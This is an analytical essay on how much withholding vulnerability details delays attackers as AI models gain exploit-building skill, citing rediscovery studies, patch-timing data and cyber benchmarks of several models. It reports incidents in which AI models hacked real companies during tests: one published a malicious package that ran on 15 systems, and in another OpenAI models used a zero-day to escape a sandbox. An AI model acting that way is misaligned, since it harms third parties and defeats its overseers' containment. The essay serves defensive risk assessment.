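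Attackers who do want to use a flaw often move quickly. In Bilge and Dumitras's data, exploits appeared within 30 days of disclosure for 42% of the vulnerabilities that malicious programs exploited. They also cite an earlier study by Frei, which covered three public archives and found that 94% of the exploits in them were created within 30 days of disclosure. Frei's figure is higher partly because the archives include demonstrations that researchers wrote, some of which criminals never used. The comparison suggests that writing an exploit was often not what delayed attackers, since many exploits existed within a month but attacks took longer to appear.

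The interval has shortened since. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated the average time from patch to exploitation at 63 days for 2018 and 2019 and five days for 2023. Few large organisations can install every patch that quickly. All of these figures predate AI models that can build exploits like those in Lee and Brumley's V8 tests, so they describe human attackers using the tools of the time.

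### How often two people find the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret helps only while nobody else finds it. Two 2017 studies tried to measure how often someone else does and got quite different results.

Herr and colleagues collected 2,679 vulnerabilities from four open-source projects. They included only flaws of high or critical severity, except in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic, where they also included medium ones. They counted a rediscovery when two parties had reported the same flaw to the software's maker. One of the parties could be the maker itself, so flaws found by Google's automated tool, which feeds junk input to Chrome until something crashes, could also count.

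| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | Found by two or more parties | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

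These rates are probably too low. Once a patch is out, people have little reason to report the flaw again, and criminals never report what they find. Some projects also keep poor records. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's list credits only one of them. Other errors push the rates up. Some people report a flaw repeatedly under different names to collect more rewards, and researchers who follow each other's work are not fully independent. The first version of Herr and colleagues' paper also counted duplicates that Google's tool had generated without any second finder. When they rechecked the data and corrected this, the rates for Chrome and Firefox fell by about three percentage points.

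The other study is *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart, from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They obtained data on 207 zero-day vulnerabilities that a private research group had gathered over 14 years. They estimated that outsiders found and made public 5.76% of such a collection within a year, and less than 1% within 90 days. Herr and colleagues' three-month figures were higher, at 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android.

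Much of the gap probably comes from the kind of flaw in each collection. RAND's came from a private group that kept vulnerabilities good enough for real operations, and skilled people may well have chosen ones that others were unlikely to notice. Herr and colleagues used whatever people had reported, including flaws that were easy to find. About 60% of RAND's collection affected closed-source software, mostly from Microsoft, while Herr and colleagues' sample was all open source.

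The two studies also measured different things. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found vulnerabilities that one private group already knew about, while Herr and colleagues measured how often any two parties found the same vulnerability. Ablon and Bogart's RAND sample is also small, with accurate dates for only about 127 vulnerabilities. Outsiders can't check it because the data is secret, whereas Herr and colleagues published their data.

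Herr and colleagues also note that the Shadow Brokers leak contained five serious vulnerabilities, one of which had already been discovered in use and then patched. That would be a rate of 20%, but they warn against relying on it because nobody knows what share of the NSA's collection leaked.

I would trust RAND's figure more for flaws that a skilled agency keeps secret, and the higher figures more for flaws in heavily searched open-source software.

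 For an AI developer deciding what to withhold, the second group matters more, because it covers the software that anyone can download and study.

Either way, most flaws had only one known finder before the fix came out, so secrecy has some value. But an attacker seldom needs one particular flaw. The Chrome records contain about 200 serious vulnerabilities a year, and an attacker who doesn't know about one can look for another. Many would not be enough for a full attack on their own. Neither study measured the chance that an attacker finds at least one usable flaw, but it must be higher than the chance of finding the particular one somebody is hiding.

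AI models may also change rediscovery rates. Herr and colleagues counted it as a rediscovery when two people found the same flaw with the same automated tool, because attackers can use widely available tools too. If thousands of people search the same code with the same AI model, they may well keep finding the same flaws.

### How much time a withheld detail buys

A withheld detail protects a target until an attacker works it out or the target installs a patch. The delay is therefore the shorter of two times:

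delay = min(time to re-derive the detail, time to patch)

If a developer withholds an exploit, attackers who already know where the flaw is can still try to write their own. Ablon and Bogart found that skilled people took a median of 22 days to turn a newly found vulnerability into a fully working exploit. On patching, a separate RAND study found that minor software updates came every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems.

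| Who is trying to build the exploit | Time to re-derive | Delay on a phone (patch after 20 days) | Delay on an industrial system (patch after 178 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled human | 22 days | 20 days | 22 days |
| AI model that can build it | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| AI model that cannot build it | Never | 20 days | 178 days |

The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- The attacker starts work on the day the developer decides to withhold the exploit.
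- The fix arrives in the next routine update, one full interval later, and everyone installs it at once. Real patching is usually slower.
- The human is as skilled as the people in RAND's sample. An ordinary criminal might need much longer or never succeed.
- The model needs eight hours. This number is only an illustration of "hours", not a measurement.

Withholding the exploit delays a skilled human at least until the phone is patched. On the industrial system, it delays them for only 22 of the 178 days before the patch, about 12%, which leaves more than five months to use the exploit. It barely delays a capable model on either system. Faster patching wouldn't lengthen that delay, but it would shorten the time in which the exploit works.

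The last two rows show how much shorter the delay is when models can build exploits as well as use them. On the industrial system, it falls from 178 days to eight hours.

If the secret is the flaw itself, the delay depends on how long someone else takes to find it, because nobody patches a flaw they don't know about. If outsiders found 5.76% of the remaining flaws every year, as in RAND's data, they would take almost 12 years to find half. At Android's rate of 21.9%, they would take a little under three years. A constant rate is a crude assumption, since rediscoveries in Android and Chrome came mostly in the first month, but the delay is still likely to be far longer than 22 days.

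Ablon and Bogart put the average life of a zero-day exploit at 6.9 years. An exploit seller in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* disputed this, putting the average closer to one year. Both estimates come from a time when people did most of the searching for flaws. If AI models make the search much faster, a flaw's location will lose value as a secret, just as the exploit does.

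### Intrusions run by AI models

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was working for the Chinese state, had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. The group got into a few of them. Claude did most of the hands-on work, largely with standard open-source tools for security testing. The campaign relied mainly on general skill, along with techniques already built into public tools.

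Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes unintended intrusions by Claude models. Anthropic had given the models capture-the-flag tasks and told them they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. These six runs affected three organisations.

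In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and the model attacked the real company. It obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application. It read login details from a page that should not have been public and used SQL injection, a well-known method of entering database commands through a website's input fields.

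The remaining run involved a software package that did not exist. The model found instructions for a fictional company's staff to install it, so it published a malicious package under that name in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used login details from that system to get further into the security company's network.

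According to Anthropic, the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and open endpoints (places where a system accepts requests without checking who sent them), and found no complex vulnerabilities. All three incidents therefore relied on general skill and a few elementary techniques. The models also needed details specific to each target, such as passwords, but they collected these from the targets as they went.

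Mythos 5, which published the malicious package, is a newer relative of the model that did so well on V8. Its success here didn't depend on that kind of exploit development. A model with no knowledge of advanced exploitation might have managed the same attack if it could write code and keep working through obstacles. But the incidents are weak evidence about well-defended targets, because the models were looking for any route to a hidden string, and a search across thousands of systems tends to end at a weak one.

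By contrast, the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, involved a zero-day. Anthropic and bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) both report that OpenAI's models exploited it to escape an isolated test environment. The models then reached Hugging Face's live systems. They were very unlikely to have learned about a zero-day from published material, so the escape probably relied on technique, general skill or both, rather than on published instance details. The two accounts don't describe the flaw in enough detail to show which.

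### Attacks that nobody noticed

All of this evidence comes from attacks that somebody detected. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic found the intrusions only because it had kept transcripts of every run and reviewed them after OpenAI's disclosure. If a criminal runs an openly available model on a private computer, no AI company has a transcript to review.

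The older records have the same gap, because Bilge and Dumitras could trace an attack only if Symantec had eventually identified the malicious file. They missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had reported, including some that attackers used against very few organisations, some where the attackers changed the file with every copy, and the one used in the attack on RSA.

This probably makes specific, reused exploits look more important than they are. Antivirus programs will eventually detect an exploit that thousands of criminals copy, but they may never detect one that an expert writes for a single target. For AI models, the bias can also work in the other direction. Developers can observe their own tests and services, where models supply most of the skill, but they rarely see an unskilled person running an exploit that somebody else packaged.

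## Tests that vary what the attacker is told

Records of real attacks can't separate skill from information, because attackers differ in both. An experiment can hold the attacker fixed. Researchers take one attacker, usually an AI model with a set of tools, and have it attempt the same targets with some detail about the flaw and then without it. The value of the detail is the difference between the two success rates:

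value of a detail = P(success with the detail) − P(success without it)

The result applies only to that attacker, those targets and that definition of success. All three have changed a great deal since 2008, and the answer has changed with them.

### What an attacker can learn from a patch

A software maker can keep quiet about a flaw, but it has to release the patch to its users. Brumley and colleagues (2008), in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, showed that a patch can be all an attacker needs. Their attacker was an automatic tool that received a program before and after the patch, with no description of what had changed.

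The tool relied on many patches adding a check on the input. In the example of the 20-character name, the patched program would reject any name that is too long. The tool compared the two versions to find the new check, worked out an input that would fail it, and tried that input on the old version, which lacked the check. It produced exploits for five Microsoft programs, typically within minutes. Brumley and colleagues warned that Windows Update delivered patches in stages, so people who received a patch early could attack those still waiting for it.

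The method depended on patches that add a check, and its inventors acknowledged that it would not always work. They also defined "exploit" broadly enough that an input that only crashed the program could count.

Brumley later co-wrote the V8 test, which also supplies a vulnerable program and its patch but sets a much harder goal. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, counting extra runs with prompts to use its full budget of turns. For one of these flaws, the public exploits were unreliable, while Mythos Preview's worked almost every time. Lee, the test's other author, said that no public information existed on the technique, and that he and the writer of a public exploit had once discussed the model's plan but dismissed it as too complex. In that case,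 at least, the model developed a better exploit than the one a cautious publisher would have withheld.

Since every model in the V8 test had the patch, measuring what such details are worth takes a different experiment.

### With and without a description

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested the same attacker with and without details of each flaw. They collected 15 publicly known vulnerabilities in open-source software, mostly websites and web applications, and rebuilt them in an isolated environment. Their attacker was OpenAI's GPT-4, connected by 91 lines of code to a web browser, a search engine, a terminal and a code interpreter. It had five attempts at each flaw.

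When GPT-4 had the public description of each flaw, it exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) in at least one attempt. Without the description, it exploited one (7%). With the description, 40% of individual attempts succeeded, so GPT-4 needed repeated attempts to reach 87%.

This looked like strong support for the view that attackers are dangerous because they know the details of specific flaws. The model, tools and targets stayed the same, but the model lost nearly all of its success without a short description of the flaw. Many such descriptions don't even explain how to exploit the flaw, so withholding them seemed a promising safeguard.

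Other results from the same experiment make this reading less convincing. GPT-3.5 and eight open models received the same descriptions and exploited nothing, so the descriptions didn't help models without enough skill. Without a description, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five.

Fang and colleagues noticed that the agent (the model together with its tools) tended to choose one type of attack and try variations on it, without going back to try another type. It took about 21 actions on average without the description and 24 with it, so it did not search longer when it had more to find. The researchers thought better planning would help, and planning is a general skill.

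GPT-4 also had access to a search engine. A description makes a good search query, so GPT-4 may have used it to find further material, possibly including working exploits. Part of the 80-point difference could come from that material rather than the description itself.

An average run cost $3.52, so five runs on each of the 15 flaws cost about $264. With the description, 30 of those 75 runs succeeded, at $8.80 per success. Without it, between one and five succeeded, at $53 to $264 per success if those runs cost the same. Either price is small for a serious criminal. But all of the successes without a description were on the same flaw, so an attacker who needed to exploit any of the other 14 would have spent the money and got nothing.

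*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with three agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications. In the zero-day setting, the agents received the application's address and a list of eight acceptable goals, such as reading protected files or logging in as the administrator. In the one-day setting, they also received the public description of the flaw. (A "one-day" here is an N-day that the target's owner has not yet patched.)

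The paper's results section and conclusion give the best success rates as 13% without the description and 25% with it, but its introduction gives 13% as the best rate with it. Either way, the difference is far less than 80 points. This doesn't show that GPT-4o needed the details less than GPT-4 had, because these targets were harder, and an agent that fails even with the description can't show any benefit from having it.

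Later agents did better than earlier ones when neither had the description. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists the best previous results on this benchmark as 25% without the description and 30% with it, a difference of two flaws out of 40. The paper's own agent, which revises its software after a failed attempt, reached 37.5% without the description when it had 16 attempts. That is higher than the previous best with the description, though the two results are not directly comparable.

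### How much each further hint adds

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger set of 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, and defined four levels of information to give the agent. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the patched one. Such an input shows that the agent has triggered the right flaw, but it is well short of a full exploit. The table shows how OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did at each level.

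| Level | What the agent receives | GPT-4.1's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vulnerable code | 3.5% |
| 1 | The code and a short description of the flaw | 9.4% |
| 2 | All of the above, plus a record of where the program crashed when the flaw was triggered | Higher than at level 1 |
| 3 | All of the above, plus the patch and the patched code | Higher than at level 1 |

The median description has 24 words, while the median project has 387,491 lines of code in more than a thousand files. The median patch changes seven lines in one file. A sentence or two that names the faulty function therefore saves a lot of searching. Even with this help, GPT-4.1 failed on more than 90% of the flaws, often because it could not construct an input that reached the faulty code in the right state. GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 both succeeded only about 10% of the time when the known triggering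 input was longer than 100 bytes, which usually means that the program expects complicated input.

In the same study, more reasoning also helped when the information stayed fixed. On a sample of 300 flaws at level 1, GPT-5 succeeded 7.7% of the time with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning, or 2.9 times as often. The description had increased GPT-4.1's success by a factor of 2.7. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that more reasoning can help about as much as a description of the flaw.

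### One particular flaw, or any flaw

At level 0, an agent gets no credit for crashing the program through a flaw other than the target. That is the right rule for measuring how much a description of one flaw helps, but real attackers seldom care which flaw they use.

In CVE-Bench, one of the three agents, AutoGPT, did better without descriptions of the flaws than with them. Zhu and colleagues found from its logs that, without a description, it could find and exploit easier flaws than the ones described. In a payroll program, for example, the public description concerned a database flaw on one page, but the login form had another that was easier to find and exploit. The descriptions probably hurt AutoGPT's performance by directing it towards harder flaws.

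While trying to trigger known flaws, Wang and colleagues' agents produced 759 inputs that crashed even the patched versions. Of these, 35 still crashed the latest versions, and they led the researchers to nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. The researchers then ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 projects with no hints. GPT-4.1 found seven new vulnerabilities and GPT-5 found 22, with four in common. These flaws had no existing descriptions that could have been withheld from the models.

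*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of success on 920 past vulnerabilities. The agent received the code but no information about the flaw. It had to trigger a flaw, then write a patch that stopped the crash without breaking the program. A final check tested whether the patch also stopped the input that triggers the flaw the researchers had in mind. Each run was limited to 90 minutes and, except in the last row, $10.

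| Model | Triggered some flaw | Also patched it | Patch also fixed the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

GPT-5.4 found and fixed a flaw in about two thirds of the tasks, but only a third of those successes involved the intended flaw. Withholding information about the intended flaw would have kept the model from finding it most of the time, but the model would usually have found another. Removing the $10 spending limit also made up for some of the missing information, raising Claude Opus 4.6's success rate at finding and patching a flaw from 37.9% to 62.6%.

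These figures probably exaggerate how easy it is to find some flaw in current software. The test uses old versions of each project, which may contain other flaws that developers have since fixed. Two different crashes can also have the same underlying cause.

Mythos Preview shows a similar pattern with full exploits. The ExploitGym test supplies a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it. The model captured the hidden string in 226 tasks, 69 of them without using the flaw it had been told about. Epoch AI also reports that, in Anthropic's analyses, the model often reached arbitrary code execution with minimal information about the vulnerability.

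The clearest 2026 result from a test without hints involves smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 contracts that thieves had exploited, all taken from reports published after the models' training data ended. The models had to find a flaw in each contract and use it to steal funds in a simulation. Mythos Preview succeeded on every contract in at least one of eight attempts, and the simulated thefts totaled $35 million.

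It had no details of the specific flaw to remember and none in the prompt, yet it still found a flaw and used it to carry out a theft. However, smart contracts are usually tiny compared with a web browser. Thieves had also already exploited every contract in the test, so each one was certain to contain a usable flaw, a guarantee that an attacker searching ordinary software doesn't have.

### Recognising a flaw in code that somebody else has chosen

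If AISLE is right that small open models can recognise several of the flaws Mythos Preview found, flaws may already be easy to locate. But anyone who shows a model the relevant code has already done much of the search.

A calculation shows how much. Take a project of the median size in CyberGym, with 387,491 lines, and split it into pieces of 100 lines. That gives about 3,875 pieces. Suppose that one contains a flaw, that the model recognises it 90% of the time, and that the model wrongly flags each sound piece with probability f. Then:

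P(a flagged piece contains the flaw) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 3,874 × f)

| False-alarm rate (f) | Expected false alarms in the project | Chance that a flagged piece contains the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 194 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 39 | 2.3% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 19% |

The 90% and the false-alarm rates are illustrations, not AISLE's results. If a tester showed models only the flawed code, those with any of these false-alarm rates would look equally good, and so would a useless model that flags everything. To tell them apart, the tester also has to show them sound code, ideally the whole project or at least the patched version of the same function.

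AISLE's claim can reasonably be defended on the grounds that nobody needs to point the model at the right code by hand. A simple program can feed every piece of a project to a small model in turn, and small models are cheap to run. But this produces a long list of suspected flaws, most of them false. Checking the list takes either a lot of human time or an agent that can trigger the real flaws, which weaker models have struggled to do. Scanning one piece at a time would also miss flaws that can be found only by following data through several files.

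The claim is therefore plausible if it means that a small model can recognize the flaws, but it is weak evidence that the model could have found them on its own and no evidence that it could have exploited them.

### How the value of a detail changes with skill

The best evidence on how this value changes between generations of models comes from tests of repairing flaws. Shi and colleagues also ran an easier version of their test, in which the agent receives an input that triggers the flaw and a record of the crash, and only has to write the patch. Patching is a defensive task, but an attacker also has to find and understand the flaw. The next table compares the easier version with the full test in two ways. The first counts a repair of any flaw in the full test, and the second counts only a repair of the intended one.

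| Model | With the details | Without them, any flaw | Without them, intended flaw | Value of the details (any flaw) | Value of the details (intended flaw) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 63 points | 75 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% | 21 points | 65 points |

Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the first 615 tasks and GPT-5.4 attempted all 920, so small differences between them mean little. The $10 limit also lowered Claude Opus 4.5's results. Without the limit, it repaired some flaw in 34.1% of tasks, which reduces the value of the details from 63 points to roughly 48. Even so, the details were worth much less to GPT-5.4 than to Claude Opus 4.5 when repairing any flaw counted, and nearly as much when only the intended flaw counted.

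Together with the results from Fang and colleagues, this suggests that the value of a detail first rises with the attacker's skill and then falls. The descriptions did not help GPT-3.5, which could not use them. They helped GPT-4 a great deal, because it could use them but rarely succeeded without them. They are less useful to a model that can search for itself. Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" would predict this pattern.

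How quickly a published description of a flaw loses value depends on what the attacker wants. Many criminals will accept any way into any company, so a capable model can give them most of what a published description would. A spy who needs to get into one well-maintained system may have only a few usable flaws to look for, so a description of one of them stays valuable longer.

### Memorised flaws and saturated tests

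Most of these tests use old, public vulnerabilities, which a model may have read about in training. A model that remembers a flaw already has the detail that the researchers think they are withholding. Suppose that it remembers a share m of the flaws, and that remembering a detail is as good as being told it. Then:

measured value = (1 − m) × true value

If a model remembered a fifth of the flaws, a true difference of 80 points would appear as 64. Memorisation therefore makes instance details look less important, and general skill more important, than they are.

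The researchers checked for this by comparing each model's success rates on flaws published before and after its training data ended. Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference for any of the four models they checked, and Shi and colleagues found none for their two. Most of the models had almost the same success rate on both groups. But GPT-4.1 succeeded on 9.7% of older flaws and 5.6% of newer ones, and GPT-5.2 on 21.7% and 13.0%. Drops of about 40% would matter if they were real, and the samples of newer flaws (only 142 for GPT-4.1) were too small to rule that out.

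The level 0 result is more reassuring, because memory should help most when the model has no description to work from. GPT-4.1 triggered five of the 142 newer flaws at that level, or 3.5%, the same as its rate on the whole set. Five successes are not many, but they show no sign that memory explains the result.

The larger problem now is saturation, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for a test to separate them. When CyberGym appeared in 2025, the best score at level 1 was about 20%. The security company depthfirst, which runs its own internal tests, reports in its post *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026 and that several companies have since claimed more than 90%. Some of the remaining failures come from faults in the test, such as descriptions that don't match the patch. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the descriptions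 are too vague to identify the flaw.

Most developers publish only their level 1 scores, as depthfirst points out, and those scores alone can't show how much the description helped. On CVE-Bench, OpenAI tests its models only in the zero-day setting, so there is no score with the description to compare against.

A saturated test also makes details seem to help less as models improve. Once a model succeeds nearly every time with the details, that score can't rise much further, while the score without them still can. This may explain part of the fall from 63 points to 21, since both models repaired more than 80% of the flaws when they had the details. On harder targets, the same details might still help GPT-5.4 a great deal. The V8 test is hard enough to check this, but researchers would have to run it again without the patches.

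## Models not trained on cyber tasks compared with stronger cyber models

Besides varying how much they tell an attacker about a flaw, researchers can compare attackers with different training. Ideally, a developer would train two copies of one model, one on ordinary software work and the other on the same work plus attacks, and test both on the same targets. The closest public substitute among leading models is a series from Anthropic, which says it did not deliberately train some of them on cyber tasks. One of these, Claude Opus 5, finds flaws about as often as Anthropic's stronger cyber model and writes many working exploits, though clearly fewer than the stronger model.

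### The dispute over Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it attributed the model's cyber ability to general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, the model's exploitation ability was a by-product of getting better at coding, and every developer that improves its coding models should expect them to gain this ability too.

Some outside observers suspect that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview directly on attacks by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Attacks suit this method well because open-source software provides a huge supply of practice targets, and checking whether an attack worked is far easier than devising one. Anthropic could also reuse the isolated environments in which it trains coding agents and the cyber exercises its safety testers had built. Mythos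 Preview improved enormously on cyber tests, substantially on software engineering and less in most other areas, and these observers think a disproportionate gain in one area usually means the developer trained for it.

They have no inside information, and the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks because an exploit either works or it doesn't. Steady improvement in the underlying skills can therefore produce a sudden rise in working exploits.

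Both explanations also give general skill a large role. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes, so a model has to succeed at some attacks before practice helps, and ordinary coding skill gets it to that point. The explanations differ on how much control a developer has. If attack practice produced most of the ability, a developer could leave out that practice and still sell a strong coding model. Filtering out documents about exploitation would not have the same effect, because a model that learns technique by trial and error doesn't need to read about it. But other developers could add the practice, and supporters of this explanation expect open models to catch up within about a year.

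In August 2025, OpenAI trained gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, specifically on cyber tasks. The trained model still did worse on cyber tests than o3, one of OpenAI's general-purpose models. In that case, the training did not make up for weaker general ability. It might help a stronger model more, because that model would succeed more often at the start and so have more to learn from.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) then found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a level similar to Mythos Preview's. AISI took this as a sign of a general trend rather than a breakthrough by one developer. General progress would explain why two companies reached similar levels at about the same time, but it could also be explained by both companies deciding to start training their models on attacks.

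The similarity also depended on the version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI notes that an early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the version partners received in April was much stronger. On the Cyber-ECI, Epoch AI's combined index of cyber tests, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of one to five months. That overlaps with the range of 3 to 13 months for the April version of Mythos Preview. Much of that version's lead came from tests that reward completed attacks. The index combines only cyber scores, so it doesn't measure whether general ability moved ahead by as much.

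### What the tests ask for

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company's report on how it tested the model, provides better evidence. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as a general-purpose model that it did not deliberately train on cybersecurity tasks, and thinks any cyber skill the model shows probably comes from general improvement. According to SecurityWeek (2026), the company presents the model's weaker exploit development as deliberate. The comparison also includes Opus 4.8, the preceding model, and Mythos 5, a stronger model that succeeded Mythos Preview.

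Anthropic ran all three models with their safeguards switched off, and each test covers a different part of an attack.

OSS-Fuzz, an internal Anthropic test, takes its targets from a Google project of the same name, which searches widely used open-source software for crashes. The model receives a fully patched program with no known flaws and a place where outside input enters it. Without any hint about what might be wrong, it has to find a flaw and get as far as it can towards exploiting it. The test has about 830 of these entry points, from 228 projects. A crash scores 0.2, increasing degrees of control over memory score 0.4 to 0.8, and control over which instructions the program runs next scores the full 1.0.

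The Firefox 147 test uses crashes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found in that version of the browser and that Mozilla fixed in the next one. The model under test receives 50 categories of crash, decides which ones look useful, and tries to build an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. It makes five attempts starting from each category, or 250 in total. An attempt earns half marks for control of a register, one of the small stores of data inside the processor. The target is the browser's JavaScript engine alone, without the sandbox and other layers that protect a real user, so an exploit that earns full marks would not necessarily take over an ordinary copy of Firefox.

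ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley's V8 test, supplies each flaw and its patch. Anthropic used two versions of the test, and in one of them the testing software prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. Each model made five attempts at each of the 41 flaws in each version, for a total of 410 attempts.

### Results for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5

Opus 4.8 is the weakest of the three and Mythos 5 the strongest, so it helps to ask how much of the distance between them Opus 5 covers:

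share of gap closed = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) / (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: found at least a crash | 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 97% |
| Firefox: register control or better | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| ExploitBench: average steps completed, out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| ExploitBench: arbitrary code execution, in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
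| Firefox: full exploits, in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits, on about 830 targets | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

The Opus 5 card gives 38.5% as the share of OSS-Fuzz targets on which Opus 4.8 scored, but this appears to be a mistake. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 gives 38.5% as the share on which Opus 4.8 failed to score, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 gives its success rate as 61.5%. Opus 5 therefore improved on Opus 4.8 by about 18 points at finding flaws, rather than the 41 points that the mistaken figure would imply.

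Opus 5 closes most of the gap in the first three rows, which give credit for finding a flaw or making partial progress, but less of it in the last three, which count only finished exploits. The OSS-Fuzz counts in the last row are so small that a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 would occur by chance about one time in twenty if the two models were equally good. Sonnet 5 is weaker than Opus 4.8 on most cyber tests, yet it scored 0.8 on two OSS-Fuzz targets, while Opus 4.8 never scored above 0.6. The Firefox difference is much too large to come from this kind of chance variation.

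These results closely fit the general-skill view's prediction that exploitation improves as general skills do. Opus 5's largest gains over Opus 4.8 were in agentic coding (writing and running code over many steps), computer use and long office tasks, and its exploitation improved too. Opus 4.8 reached code execution on V8 in 2 of its 410 attempts, while Opus 5 did so 99 times without any deliberate cyber training.

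Opus 5's results also make Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview more believable. Mythos Preview did slightly worse than Opus 5 on ExploitBench, where it completed an average of 9.90 steps, and on OSS-Fuzz, where it found at least a crash on 76.7% of targets. A model can evidently reach that level on some cyber tests without deliberate training on attacks. But Mythos Preview was better at finishing exploits on OSS-Fuzz, with 12 complete exploits to Opus 5's four, and on Firefox, with a success rate of 70.8% to Opus 5's 52.4%. Training on attacks could explain that part of its ability.

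Sonnet 5 shows that general progress does not improve every cyber skill at once. Anthropic did not deliberately train this model on cyber tasks either, and the model wrote no full exploits in Firefox or V8. It did better than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, on OSS-Fuzz, failing to score on 45.5% of targets instead of 68.4%. But it did worse on CyberGym, where a model must trigger a known flaw from a short description. Its success rate there was 52.7%, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Developers therefore can't safely infer a model's exploitation ability from its coding scores, even if the two usually rise together.

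### The Firefox figures in detail

The Firefox test shows the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 most clearly because it has many attempts and separates partial from full success. The rate of full exploits rose from 8.8% for Opus 4.8 to 52.4% for Opus 5, a gain of 43.6 points without deliberate cyber training. Mythos 5 reached 88.4%, 36 points higher than Opus 5.

| Model | Attempts with register control or better | Full exploits | Share of those attempts that ended in a full exploit |
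|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 172 | 22 | 13% |
| Opus 5 | 218 | 131 | 60% |
| Mythos 5 | 225 | 221 | 98% |

Opus 5 gained partial control almost as often as Mythos 5 did, so nearly all of the difference in their results comes from the attempts that got that far. Mythos 5 almost always finished those attempts, while Opus 5 failed to finish two in five.

This looks like the pattern that the specialist-technique view predicts, since the models separate between partial control and a working exploit. But reliability alone could produce something similar, because small error rates multiply over a long task. Suppose that going from register control to a full exploit takes ten further steps, and that a model gets each one right with probability p. Then:

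P(full exploit) = p^10

If an exploit took ten steps and each had to go right, Opus 4.8's 13% would correspond to getting each step right about 81% of the time, Opus 5's 60% to about 95%, and Mythos 5's 98% to about 99.8%. Ten steps is only an illustration, but a model that makes fewer mistakes at everything could finish far more exploits without knowing any extra techniques. On the same assumption, though, Opus 5 would make mistakes at each step about 25 times as often as Mythos 5. That difference is surprisingly large for two models that score about the same on many general tests, so specialist knowledge or practice may explain some of it.

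A bigger problem with treating the 250 attempts as separate challenges is that a model may choose among the crashes it is given, so it can return to the same easy flaw repeatedly. *Firefox 147*, an outside summary of Anthropic's earlier tests of Mythos Preview, reports that with the two easiest flaws removed, the model still made some progress in 85.2% of attempts, but its rate of full exploits fell to 4.4%. It used four different flaws to reach code execution, whereas Opus 4.6 relied on one.

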